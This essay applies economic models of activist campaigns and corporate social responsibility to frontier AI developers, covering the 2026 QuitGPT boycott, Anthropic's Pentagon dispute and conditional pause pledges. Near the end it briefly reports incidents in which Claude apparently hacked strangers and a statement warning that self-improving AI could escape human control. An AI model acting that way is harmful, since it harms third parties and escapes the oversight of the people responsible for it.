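|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30 | $50 |
| $20 | $45 | $65 |
| $30 | $52 | $72 |

The confrontational activist has only $10 of its own. If the cooperative activist contributes another $10, the offer the cooperative activist receives rises by $15, a net gain of $5. A second $10 would raise that offer by only $7, but the firm facing the campaign would also concede $7 more, because in this model it concedes as much as the campaign would hurt it. A cooperative activist that cares about what both groups achieve therefore gets $14 for the second $10 and contributes $20 in all, while one that cares only about its own results stops at $10.

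One group can also help the other with staff or joint press conferences, and a donor can achieve the same effect by funding both. In 2013 the Tides Foundation, which collects donations and passes them on, gave $97,000 to RAN and over $100,000 each to Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund. A donor trying to exploit the flank effect would spread its money this way, but so would a donor that simply approved of all three groups.

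### An experiment with online participants

The experiment was about internet privacy. Participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, each played one of two activists or one of two firms that track internet users for advertisers. One firm already had a basic privacy policy, but the payoffs gave neither firm an advantage. Participants earned between $1.00 and $1.50 for 6 to 12 minutes of play, and 837 of them gave usable responses.

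The model predicts offers of $50, $65 and $72 at the three levels of harm. The actual averages were $8 to $14 lower, as expected if firms are unsure which of them the activist prefers. Caution could also explain the lower offers, since a firm can lose more than the harm by offering too much but not by offering too little. Caution doesn't explain why the firm with the privacy policy offered less than its rival, or why 69 percent of the participants playing the cooperative activist chose that firm, even though the offers they saw from both firms were drawn at random from the same range. Confrontational players who could treat the firms differently also spent less against the one with the policy, about $12 compared with $21 against the other.

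Of the cooperative players, 32 percent contributed nothing to the confrontational campaign, half gave $10 and 17 percent gave $20. Yet 58 percent said they cared about what both activists achieved, which should have led them to give $20. Either many of them missed the connection between the campaign and the offers, or they later overstated how much they had cared about the other activist.

Baron, Neale and Rao say that they wanted to calibrate the theory, not test it. The theory allows for activists with and without favourites, so they used the experiment to find out which way the favouritism runs and how large it is. Participants, who had just read a page of instructions, tended to reward a firm for a good record, and a third of them saw no point in funding the other activist. Professional activists have had years to learn the benefits of such funding. They also meet the same firms repeatedly,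 whereas the participants chose once and never interacted. The researchers combined the participants' choices afterwards in a simulation.

The evidence that offers rise with the threatened harm is weaker than it looks, because each participant playing a firm saw the three levels of harm in ascending order. The researchers also excluded anyone who lowered an offer as the harm rose, reasoning that these participants had probably misunderstood the game.

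Participants' views of how extreme the activists were made no clear difference to which firm they chose or how much they contributed. This is not good evidence against the idea that radicals make moderates look reasonable, because everyone read about the same two activists and the experiment never varied how radical they were.

### When radicals put people off

Radicals may also reduce the public support that moderates depend on. Espinosa and Treich (2021), in *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs*, tested two messages about eating meat on 307 people in a French university laboratory. One group read a text urging them to eat less meat and avoid products from intensive farms. Another read the same facts under a different title, with a last paragraph urging them to give up all animal products. A third group read nothing.

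The moderate text weakened people's justifications for eating meat by 5.2 points out of 100 and the radical text by 3.4, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants could then give part of €10 to an animal-protection charity, sign two petitions and subscribe to a newsletter about plant-based food. The moderate text had no significant effect on these actions, and the radical text may have made people less willing to take them. Espinosa and Treich conclude that people resented the pressure, and that their resentment outweighed the effect of their changed beliefs.

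Some of the actions were fairly moderate, such as petitioning for a daily vegetarian option in schools. The radical text didn't raise support for these actions, although it should have if radicals made moderate requests look reasonable. However, no participant heard from both kinds of group, as people do in real life, and the experiment measured only immediate reactions.

A backlash like this would weaken the moderate's own threat against the firm. In the earlier example of a contested campaign, the activist had an even chance of beating the firm. If a radical's message halves public support for the cause and the firm resists as hard as before, that chance falls to one third. The moderate then gains from the radical only if the radical's threat to the firm makes up for this loss.

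### The best campaign for a radical

A radical group rarely has enough people to attack every firm it objects to. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky ask how it should use a limited number of disruptive actions, such as blockades, when only the firms know how much an attack would hurt them. They conclude that, when firms look alike from outside, the group should hold a kind of auction in which each firm offers a concession. The group attacks the firms that offer least, up to the number it can manage, and the rest all make the same concession in return for a guarantee against attack.

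In this example, five firms would lose 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 from an attack. As in the earlier example with losses spread evenly between 0 and 6, the activist wants a concession of 3 from each firm and would rather attack than accept less. Each firm does best to offer exactly what it would lose from an attack, because its offer determines whether the activist attacks it but not how much it concedes.

| Attacks the activist can manage | Attacks carried out | Concession from each other firm | Total conceded |
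|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

With one attack available, a firm has to offer only slightly more than the weakest bidder to be safe, so a small offer is enough. In the last row, the activist never uses its third attack, but having it in reserve raises the total from 6 to 9, because a firm that offered less than 3 would now face an attack. A donor who looked only at the number of attacks carried out would wrongly conclude that the extra money was wasted.

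The attacked firms concede nothing, so a count of successful attacks would put this activist's success rate at zero. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky cite a study of more than 8,800 French firms, which found that heavier attacks on an industry's large firms led its smaller firms to do more for social responsibility. Testing the model requires this kind of evidence, about firms that the activists had not attacked.

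The auction also affects how firms respond to illegal protests. If prosecutions deter activists, all firms benefit. But a trial gives activists a platform and may win them sympathy, which makes the firm that prosecutes a more attractive target. So each firm would prefer that another firm prosecute. After activists occupied Amazon's Paris offices in July 2019, the company did not file a complaint.

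### Competing for donors across borders

In the bidding game, a cooperative activist that contributed $10 to its confrontational counterpart made a net gain of $5. It might still refuse to contribute if the two compete for donations, because making the confrontational activist's campaign more successful could draw donors away. It would keep the money if contributing made it lose more than $5 in donations.

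In *Local Global Watchdogs* (Koenig, Krautheim and colleagues, 2021), campaigns do not compete for donors' money, because donors pay for any campaign that seems important enough to them, however many others they already support. A campaign's importance is the group's ability to attract attention, multiplied by how much of the firm's product people in the group's country buy and by how much of the criticised ingredient the product contains.

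Suppose a campaign needs a score of 12 to attract funding, and two chocolate makers use the same share of questionable palm oil. A group of ordinary skill would score 12 with a campaign against the larger firm and 4 with one against the smaller firm, so it can raise money only to target the larger one. A group three times as skilled can raise money to target either. Large firms therefore face groups of both kinds, while small firms face only the more skilled ones. Koenig and colleagues find this pattern in a commercial database of 102,532 campaigns by 4,343 groups between 2010 and 2019.

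The model also explains why groups that raise money only at home campaign abroad. In 2017 the German group Rainforest Rescue criticised Mars, an American company, for buying cocoa linked to deforestation in Ivory Coast. German donors cared because Germans eat Mars chocolate. In about 74 percent of the campaigns in the database, the firm or the criticised conduct was in the group's own country, while 60 percent involved at least one foreign country.

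Among campaigns that involved three different countries, doubling the distance between the firm's country and the place of the criticised conduct was associated with 2 to 5 percent fewer campaigns. The distance between that place and the activist made no detectable difference. This fits the model, because firms buy more from nearby suppliers, whose ingredients then make up more of the product. Koenig and colleagues kept the result about the firm's distance as a main finding in the version published in 2025. However, when the sample includes campaigns with a domestic element, one of the two statistical methods in the working paper no longer detects it. The criticised conduct recorded in the database also may not have taken place at a supplier.

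### Settlements that do not bind other activists

Even if an activist keeps its promise not to return, its settlement does not bind other activists. In Koenig and colleagues' database, roughly 20 percent of the firms faced about 80 percent of the campaigns. Each of these firms faced about 36 campaigns on average over the decade, compared with about two for each of the others. Many of these campaigns may have been only critical statements, but a famous company clearly can't stop them all by settling with one group.

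If a second activist may campaign whether or not the firm settles with the first, the value of that settlement depends on how the damage from the two campaigns combines. Suppose, as in the first numerical example, that conceding costs the firm 4 and a campaign costs it 6. If two campaigns do no more damage than one, refusing costs the firm 6. Settling costs it 4, plus 6 if the second activist campaigns, so the firm should settle only if the chance of that is below one third. If each campaign does separate damage, the second activist costs the firm the same either way, and the first settlement is worth as much as before.

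The cooperative activist has more to lose from attacks on its partner. In the bidding game, firms offered 50 because a partnership protected them completely from a harm of 30. If the confrontational activist attacks the partner half the time, the protection is worth only 15 and the offers fall to 35. A confrontational activist's threat therefore helps a cooperative activist most when the cooperative activist's partners are safe from attack.

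Radicals often have reasons to campaign against a firm that has already settled with a moderate. The publicity alone may be worth the cost of a campaign, and radicals may also want more than the moderate obtained. In the simplified version of Baron's 2016 model, a moderate settles for a standard of 10. That is just enough to keep radicals away from a firm with a 25 percent chance of losing a campaign, but a firm with a 50 percent chance of losing would need a standard of 14, so the moderate's settlement doesn't protect the more vulnerable firm.

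Cooperating with one activist group may not protect a firm from others. PETA was still working with McDonald's on animal welfare in 2004 when the Animal Rights Militia, an extremist group, attacked two of the company's restaurants in California. Any protection may also cover only the issue on which the firm cooperates. Wal-Mart's work with the Environmental Defense Fund did not stop union-backed activists from campaigning over its treatment of unions.

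Chiroleu-Assouline and Lambert-Mogiliansky avoid the problem by assuming that activist groups respect each other's campaigns and compete for public support by choosing different targets or different times. Without this assumption, their activist would be offering a guarantee it could not honour. A firm could instead require several groups to sign the same settlement, but then each group could hold out for better terms, and any group that refused to sign would get all the publicity from a new campaign.

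## Moral and strategic motives for good conduct

In December 2003, eight years after the Brent Spar affair, Shell claimed in an advertisement in The Economist that "a principle isn't a principle unless it costs you money" and that a company that cares how it makes its money will make money. Besley and Ghatak (2007) quote both claims in *Retailing public goods*. Readers who believed both claims could not tell from Shell's conduct whether it was following a principle or making an investment.

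A firm may improve its practices because customers will pay for the improvement, because it fears a campaign, or because its managers believe the improvement is right. Baron uses "corporate social performance" for any good conduct that goes beyond the law, and "corporate social responsibility" only for conduct that comes from moral duty. *Meeting with David Baron and introducing private politics* (Bastianutti, 2011) reports that Baron considers most good conduct strategic. The examples of moral conduct include Unilever leaving Bulgaria over corruption, though Bastianutti suspects that even these cases had an economic motive.

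### What an outsider would have to see

Suppose an improvement costs 4, and three firms each have only one of these motives. Activists then boycott a rival of all three. The table shows what the improvement is worth to each firm.

| Firm's motive | Before the boycott | After the boycott |
|---|---|---|
| Customers will pay | 2 | 5 |
| Fear of a campaign costing 6 | 1.2 (20 percent chance) | 4.8 (80 percent chance) |
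| Belief that it is right | 5 | 5 |

All three firms have improved by the end of the boycott, so an outsider who arrives then can't tell their motives apart. An outsider who watched from the start knows that the principled firm improved first, but can distinguish the other two only after the activist moves on. The frightened firm returns to its old practices, if it can, once the chance of a campaign falls below two thirds. The firm that improved for its customers keeps the new practices as long as they pay for them. A firm that sells only to other businesses is also useful to watch, because it can't attract angry shoppers looking for a new supplier.

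This test can fail in two ways. If the activist can afford only one campaign, the boycott of a rival makes the other firms safer, so a firm motivated by fear of a boycott does less. A principled firm may also react to the boycott, because its managers had avoided finding out about the problem. Bénabou and Tirole (2010), in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility*, describe an experiment in which people could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the equal split. When they didn't know what the stranger would get but could find out for free, half chose not to find out and took the $6. A boycott that publicizes the facts means managers can no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

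Most firms probably have mixed motives. If an improvement costs a firm 4, and attracting customers, fear of activists and moral belief are each worth 1.5 to it, the firm will improve because the three motives together are worth 4.5. Removing any one of them would stop the improvement, so none can be singled out as the firm's real motive.

Comparing more and less competitive industries is another way to test whether good conduct is moral or strategic. Fernández-Kranz and Santaló, according to Bastianutti, argued that moral conduct should not depend on how competitive an industry is. They found better conduct in more competitive industries and concluded that it was strategic. Baron and his co-authors found no such effect after allowing for unobserved differences between firms. The test is doubtful because firms with thin profit margins have less money to spend on acting morally, so moral conduct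 might decline with competition.

### Does the public care why a firm improved?

In Baron's 2001 model, the activist depends on public support, so a firm's motive affects the outcome if it changes how the public treats the firm.

Suppose an improvement costs a firm 4 and earns it goodwill worth 3. There is an even chance that an activist will demand the improvement, and the firm would concede because a campaign would cost it 6. If the public gives goodwill to any firm that improves, volunteering costs the firm 1 and waiting costs it 0.5 on average, so it waits. If the public gives no goodwill to a firm that improves under threat, conceding costs 4 and waiting costs 2 on average, so the firm volunteers at a cost of 1. Withholding goodwill for forced improvements therefore encourages firms to improve before activists threaten them. But these firms are also acting strategically, and the public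 may stop giving them goodwill if it realises this.

Bénabou and Tirole explain how firms get less credit for good conduct when more of them adopt it. Suppose 20 of 100 firms are principled, and the public gives each firm that improves goodwill equal to 10 times the probability that it is principled. Each improving firm receives 10 if only the principled firms improve, but 2 if a campaign makes all 100 improve. The campaign improves the conduct of 80 firms but takes away most of the principled firms' goodwill, though a firm that still refused would now look much worse.

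A direct test would show people two firms with identical conduct, one that volunteered and one that gave in to a boycott. The nearest experiments Bénabou and Tirole describe involve individuals and payments instead of firms and threats. In one, by Ariely and colleagues, people did tasks to earn money for charity. Paying the participants too raised their effort much less, or even lowered it, when others were watching, apparently because they did not want to look greedy. This difference disappeared when they worked for themselves or for an unpopular organisation. This suggests that people expect others to discount good deeds done for a reward, but the experiment did not test whether others discount deeds done under threat.

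People also respond to the results of a firm's conduct. HEC Stories' *CSR and Market Capitalization* reports an experiment with 755 online participants acting as investors. When a company raised its dividend by taking a dollar per share away from charities, participants would invest 90 cents less per share. A firm that gave the dollar back under pressure might recover that investment whatever people thought of its motives.

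### A principled firm and a self-interested rival

In 2009 Baron modelled a morally managed firm that competes with a self-interested one. Citizens who care about good conduct can buy the better product, hold the firm's shares, give to charity themselves or fund an activist. The activist chooses which firm to campaign against.

Suppose a firm recovers a quarter of its spending on improvements from customers, and the managers of a principled firm value the improvements at another quarter of that spending. If the spending is x, conceding costs a self-interested firm 0.75x and the principled firm 0.5x. When the activist threatens a harm of 3, the self-interested firm will therefore spend up to 4 to avoid it, and the principled firm up to 6. An activist seeking the largest concession would target the principled firm. The table shows how this changes if customers care about motives.

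| How customers treat forced improvements | Self-interested firm spends | Principled firm spends |
|---|---|---|
| The same as voluntary ones | 4 | 6 |
| They pay nothing for them | 3 | 4 |
| They pay nothing, and conceding also costs the principled firm 1.5 in goodwill for its past conduct | 3 | 2 |

Baron finds that the activist is more likely to target the principled firm if citizens don't distinguish moral conduct from forced conduct. If they do, conceding may damage the principled firm's reputation. The self-interested firm has no such reputation to lose, so the activist does better targeting it.

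In Baron's model, stronger activists raise more money, target self-interested firms and obtain more, while weaker ones target principled firms. One possible reason is that a principled firm has less left to improve. Suppose it can spend only 6 more, and customers treat all improvements alike. An activist that threatens a loss of 3 still prefers the principled firm, but one that threatens a loss of 9 can get 12 from the self-interested firm.

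The link between good conduct and profit can therefore be positive or negative. When the weak activist wins 6 from the principled firm, that firm's profit falls by 4.5, and a researcher would find that the better-behaved firm earns less even though customers reward good conduct. If the strong activist appears instead, the self-interested firm loses 9 and the principled firm loses nothing.

In *The Economics and Politics of Corporate Social Performance*, Baron, Harjoto and Jo (2011) looked for links between conduct, social pressure and financial performance in data on more than 1,600 firms. Better-behaved firms and less profitable firms both came under more pressure from activists and governments, as expected if pressure goes to soft targets. Overall, conduct and financial performance were uncorrelated. The correlation was positive in consumer markets, where buyers can reward a firm, and negative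 in industrial markets.

An earlier working paper with the same title, covering 1996 to 2004, found that financial performance rose with good conduct across the whole sample. Because this result changed so much between versions, it deserves caution. The finding about soft targets appears in both versions.

In consumer markets, more profitable firms behaved better. Baron and his co-authors interpret this as managers spending on good causes when they can afford to. Shareholders pay for that spending, which makes it a less flattering form of moral motive. Bénabou and Tirole give the example of Tyco, which donated $35 million over ten years to charities that its chief executive had chosen.

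### Principle under competition

Besley and Ghatak ask how much good conduct a competitive market can support when some customers care about it but no firms do. Suppose ten customers care about a public good, such as cleaner air, that benefits all of them no matter who pays for it. Each unit costs 1, and when g units already exist, each customer values one more at 10/g. Firms can build the public good into their products and charge for it.

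When the total supply is g units, each of the ten customers values another unit at 10/g. A unit costs 1, so customers stop paying for more once the total reaches 10, or one unit per product. Together they value another unit at 100/g, so the best total is 100. Besley and Ghatak prove that the market supplies exactly as much as customers would have supplied through voluntary donations, with the same free riding.

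A principled firm can't do much better by putting more virtue into each product. If it put in 2 units of virtue and all ten customers bought from it, each would pay only about 1.05 extra, because a customer who switched to an ordinary product would still benefit from the 18 units in the other nine customers' purchases. The owner would have to cover the remaining 0.95 per product.

Investors may be willing to cover the cost of a firm's good conduct. Bastianutti quotes Baron's observation that an investor can replicate a socially responsible firm by holding ordinary shares and making their own gifts to charity. If a firm earns 10 and gives away 2, an investor who would have given the 2 anyway will value the firm as highly as an ordinary one that earns 10. An investor who values the gift at only half its cost will pay 1 less, and a founder who sells shares to such investors bears that loss.

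Free riding is hard to overcome even when people are altruistic. *Morally Motivated Self-Regulation* (Baron, 2010) assumes that people's altruism is reciprocal and stronger towards those close to them socially and economically. For example, if contributing costs a person 4 and they value it at 10 times the share of others who contribute, they will contribute only if that share exceeds 40 percent. A label that shows who contributes can lead such people to start contributing.

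If contributing costs 4, someone who would value it at only 3 even if everybody else contributed won't be swayed by a label, but will contribute if the penalty for not doing so is more than 1. Baron finds that labels and certifiers can't take self-regulation beyond what unconditional altruists would do. Organisations that enforce good conduct and pressure from activists both extend it further, and for-profit enforcers are more aggressive than non-profit ones. Fear of punishment and moral principle can therefore support each other, since a threat against those who shirk reassures those who contribute only if others do.

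Firms also have to be believed. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a firm that cheats saves the cost of good conduct, and if customers find out, it loses all its future profit from them. With a discount factor δ and a chance q of discovery, it stays honest only if customers pay at least

(1 − δ + qδ)/(qδ)

times what the good conduct costs. At δ = 0.8 and q = 0.5, this is 1.5. In the example, the higher price cuts the total from 10 units to 6.7.

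Ethical firms in this model earn more on each sale, although their managers have no moral motives. To establish themselves, they must first spend the equivalent of those future profits on advertising. A study that started after the advertising had ended would leave out this expense and find that ethical conduct is profitable.

### Should firms supply public goods at all?

Besley and Ghatak agree with Milton Friedman that firms should leave public goods to a government that works perfectly, but they argue that firms have a role when the government fails. For example, if the ten customers who care about the public good are a minority of voters, a government that follows the majority supplies none of it, so the firms' 10 units are a clear gain.

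If the people who care are ten of 16 voters, they control the government and make everyone share the bill. Each then pays only 1/16 of the cost of a unit and votes for 160 units, more than the ideal 100. Even so, the total gain to society is 127 higher than with the firms' 10 units, and only 13 lower than it would be with the ideal number. The six who don't care would have been better off with the firms.

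Firms have the clearest advantage over charities when the public good is part of how they make the product. For example, Nike can reduce child labour in its suppliers' factories more cheaply than a charity can. Besley and Ghatak see no such argument for firms sponsoring the arts, and they note that a charity's managers have less to gain from cheating because they can't keep the profits.

Bénabou and Tirole agree that governments fail, for instance when lobbies capture them or the harm occurs in another country. Besley and Ghatak's model treats a cause as worth supporting if customers will pay for it, but Bénabou and Tirole have less confidence in the people who pay. They point out that people prefer good deeds that others can see and so buy hybrid cars when insulating their houses would do more for the environment. A firm that caters to such customers will also neglect less visible measures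 that would do more good.

Private supply may also weaken demand for public supply. Kaul and Luo argue in *The Political (dis)economies of Csr* that if private supply crowds out the state, the people whom firms leave out end up worse off than before.

### Are principled firms punished for their principles?

The argument that they are runs as follows:

1. A principled firm concedes more readily, because it partly wants what the activist wants.
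2. Activists choose the firms that concede most readily.
3. Being chosen costs a firm money.
4. Principle therefore costs more than it would without activists, and fewer firms can afford it.

The first premise holds only for demands the firm agrees with. Managers who think a demand is wrong may refuse it on principle, even when a self-interested firm would give in to be left alone. The second premise depends on the activist and the public. In Baron's 2009 model, a principled firm has most to fear from weak activists and from customers who can't tell forced conduct from voluntary conduct.

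Activists may also go easy on a firm with a good record, as participants did in the online experiment in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy*. Professional activists, however, have more to lose by going easy on a firm that would concede. In Besley and Ghatak's model, they also have a public-spirited reason to press the ethical firm, because its customers want more of the public good, whereas pressure on ordinary firms makes indifferent customers pay for it. In the example, though, pressure can raise the ethical firms' contribution only from 1 unit per product to about 1.05 before their customers leave.

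The third premise omits the commercial advantage of being principled. Customers who trust a firm's owner don't have to pay 1.5 times the cost of good conduct to keep the firm honest, so a principled firm can charge less than an unprincipled one that makes the same promise. Besley and Ghatak mention the Body Shop, which built its reputation on its socially minded founder. A firm has this advantage only if customers can recognise that it is principled, and unprincipled rivals have a strong incentive to pretend that they are too. Investors seem to offer principled firms less protection. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study in which share prices fell by about 1 percent in the week after bad news about a firm's social conduct, but did not rise after good news.

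Employees who share the firm's aims may accept lower pay. If 100 of them would each work for 0.05 less, the principled firm in the earlier example saves 5, which is more than the 4.5 the weak activist costs it. But the same employees may side with the activist on the next demand, which would make the firm an easier target.

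## What the models predict for the companies building frontier AI

"Frontier" AI means the most capable current systems. In late 2026 the strongest public ones come from three American companies: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Chinese developers are some months behind. Someone who uses a chatbot for letters and recipes can switch to a rival in minutes. Switching takes more work for a business that has built its software around one model, and a government agency may have signed a long contract. Activists can therefore recruit individuals easily, but much of the money comes from businesses and governments.

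Meeting some activist demands would lose a developer a contract or a political ally, but slowing down would hurt it far more if its rivals kept going. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

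### QuitGPT

The largest consumer campaign against an AI company so far began in early 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. A loose group of activists urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. They objected to the donations and to the US immigration agency ICE screening résumés with a system that ran on an OpenAI model. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, the organisers had counted 17,000 pledges at that point, and OpenAI had not responded publicly.

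Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over how Claude could be used. Anthropic wanted guarantees that nobody would use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, while the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to grant it, even though the company risked losing a $200 million contract. Hours after the talks failed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put his company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of agreeing to "any lawful purpose", including surveillance and killer robots, while Altman said that the Pentagon had shown "a deep respect for safety".

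The campaign's count soon reached 1.5 million. It passed 2.5 million in the week that demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store, according to Fox 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). These totals combine people who cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using ChatGPT or only shared the campaign on social media. By June the count was four million, based on website signatures, share counts and app usage data.

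In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose wrongdoing, the organisers put the total at 4.5 million but estimated that they had directly caused only a little over 200,000 cancellations. If each of those people paid $20 a month, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so about one user in 4,500 cancelled. The organisers also claimed a $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's market value, but the company's shares were not trading, so this figure must have been calculated rather than observed. They also reported that uninstalls rose almost 600 percent just after the Pentagon deal, which means little without the usual number of uninstalls. Many of the people who left were probably using the free version. When free users leave, OpenAI loses no subscriptions and saves the cost of answering them, but it has fewer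 people to show advertisements to.

In June, the Tom's Guide article *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* still described ChatGPT as enormously popular, and OpenAI had reportedly filed confidential paperwork to sell shares. Neither shows how many subscribers OpenAI would have had without the boycott. Monthly figures for cancellations and new subscriptions would be much better evidence than the campaign's totals.

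QuitGPT demanded that OpenAI's executives stop giving money to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds, and that the company refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The organisers promised to stop only once OpenAI had met both demands and someone had verified it. Altman said that the Pentagon contract contained "technical safeguards" against abuse. According to the organisers, he also told his staff that he had handled the deal badly. The campaign was still running in June.

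### Somewhere else to go

In the models by Innes and Haan, a boycott of one firm works by sending customers to another. This suggests that activists will do best with a demand that some rival already meets, and badly with a demand that every company stop. Suppose each sympathiser values supporting a boycott at 3, and would lose 1 by switching to another chatbot and 10 by giving up chatbots altogether. Every sympathiser will then join a boycott of one company but not a boycott of them all.

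The QuitGPT boycott mostly fits the models. OpenAI accepted what Anthropic had just refused at a visible cost, and many users moved to Claude. The organisers say friends who heard about the donations told them they would "just switch". The organisers also quote the historian Rutger Bregman, who thinks the most effective consumer boycotts are "narrow, and they are easy".

Other details fit less well. The campaign also recommended Google's Gemini, but Farrant describes Anthropic as the last major AI firm not yet supplying a new internal military network. Some boycotters were therefore probably switching to a company no closer to their demands than OpenAI was. The count had been climbing before the Pentagon deal, and the quarrel was widely reported, which could have enlarged a boycott even if no rival had taken a stand.

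So far QuitGPT resembles the weak, lasting boycott in Innes's model, which moves some customers without making the target give in. We should expect this from the sums involved. On the organisers' own estimate of cancellations, the boycott cost OpenAI perhaps $48 million a year, whereas refusing the Pentagon had put a $200 million contract at risk for Anthropic, as well as its relations with the government. Institutions might pose a larger threat. The organisers mention a supporter at the University of Edinburgh who gathered 500 signatures for cancelling a contract worth over a million dollars a year, the equivalent of more than 4,000 individual subscriptions.

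In September 2026, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called for a boycott with no compliant rival. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of chatbots, wants developers to pause until they can make their systems reliable. His supporters can't switch from ChatGPT to Claude, because Anthropic is a target too. He doesn't object to older kinds of AI, such as search engines and route planners, but these are poor substitutes for someone who writes software with Claude all day.

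If only one company gave in to Marcus, it would also lose the customers who were not boycotting it. He expects the objection that China would carry on, and proposes making a deal with China. That would remove the problem, but a consumer boycott of American companies puts no direct pressure on the Chinese government. Marcus calls the boycott a last resort, which he favours because he has lost faith in American politicians. It might still help publicise a treaty or a law, an effect the models of switching customers don't cover.

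### Attacking a reputation for safety

A company that says it cares about safety looks like an easy target for activists, with sympathetic managers and a reputation to lose. Anthropic fits this description better than any other developer. Its founders left OpenAI largely because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously, and the company warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

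On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also say the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, although it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included the economist Oliver Hart, a co-author of *Exit versus Voice*, and Bregman, whose case for boycotting ChatGPT had helped send users to Claude.

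The organisers write that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". The activist in Lyon and Maxwell's model behaves the same way, punishing a firm that claims to do more than it does and sparing one that claims nothing. The danger is also the same, because a developer that sees what happened to Anthropic may decide to talk less about risk.

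The statement fits Baron and Diermeier's model less well because it makes no demand. In that model, a soft target is valuable because it is likely to agree to what the activist asks. The list of names may explain why the statement asks for nothing. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that it includes both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. They could agree on a criticism but are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead. The statement is closer to the campaigns in Abito and colleagues' model, where the activist damages a firm's reputation without offering a settlement.

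If the statement was meant to deter investors, it failed. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company's value rose to about $1.76 trillion on the first day and slipped towards $1 trillion over the next week or so, but too many things affect a new share's price to attribute the fall to the statement. Fioretti and colleagues found that campaigns in the week of a shareholder meeting bring attention but change little, and a statement on the eve of a share sale may have the same effect.

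Anthropic disagrees that it should have stayed behind the frontier. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson responding to criticism in general said the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. Amodei had made the argument at more length in October, in a reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. He thinks a careful company influences the others much more if it is at the frontier. He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost, including supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, blocking dangerous biological uses of its models, delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

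Calvin listed evidence for the opposite view, including $500 billion of deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business and noted that they predated the industry's calls to slow down. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some other episodes better, such as a letter to Congress that blamed a "misconfiguration" for incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers. Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that the sacrifices were real but that circumstances forced some of them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, is much harsher, and told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

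In the models, a sacrifice is evidence of principle only if a self-interested company would not have made it. If refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic 5 in lost business and brought in customers worth 2, only a company that valued the principle at 3 or more would have refused. If the new customers were worth 6, any company would have refused. The inference depends on what Anthropic expected when it refused, but outsiders can see only the contract it gave up and the users it gained.

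QuitGPT targeted OpenAI, which has the most famous chatbot, so the two best-known campaigns of 2026 don't show whether safety claims attract activists more than fame does.

### From lone promises to conditional ones

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy sets out when the company should slow development or strengthen its safeguards. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its rivals did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. In June it said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). Lawfare quotes the new pledge as "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

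The joint standards described earlier lead us to expect this change, since a company that bears a cost alone loses business to its rivals. For the same reason, a conditional pledge works only if cheating is discovered soon enough. Suppose a joint pause is worth 2 a month to each of two developers, while secretly continuing as the other pauses is worth 3. If both continue, each gets 0. Suppose also that each month counts for 0.8 times the one before, because early months matter most in a race. Keeping the pause is then worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. If inspectors need four months to discover a cheat, after which both sides go back to racing, cheating is worth 8.9. If they need five months, cheating is worth 10.1, which is more than keeping the pause, so the pause collapses.

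The chance that every developer joins also falls as the number of developers grows. If two others would each join with a probability of 90 percent, independently, the chance that both do is 81 percent. With five others, the chance that all of them join is 59 percent. A pledge that covers only developers "at or near the frontier" is therefore easier to fulfil, but someone can dispute which developers qualify.

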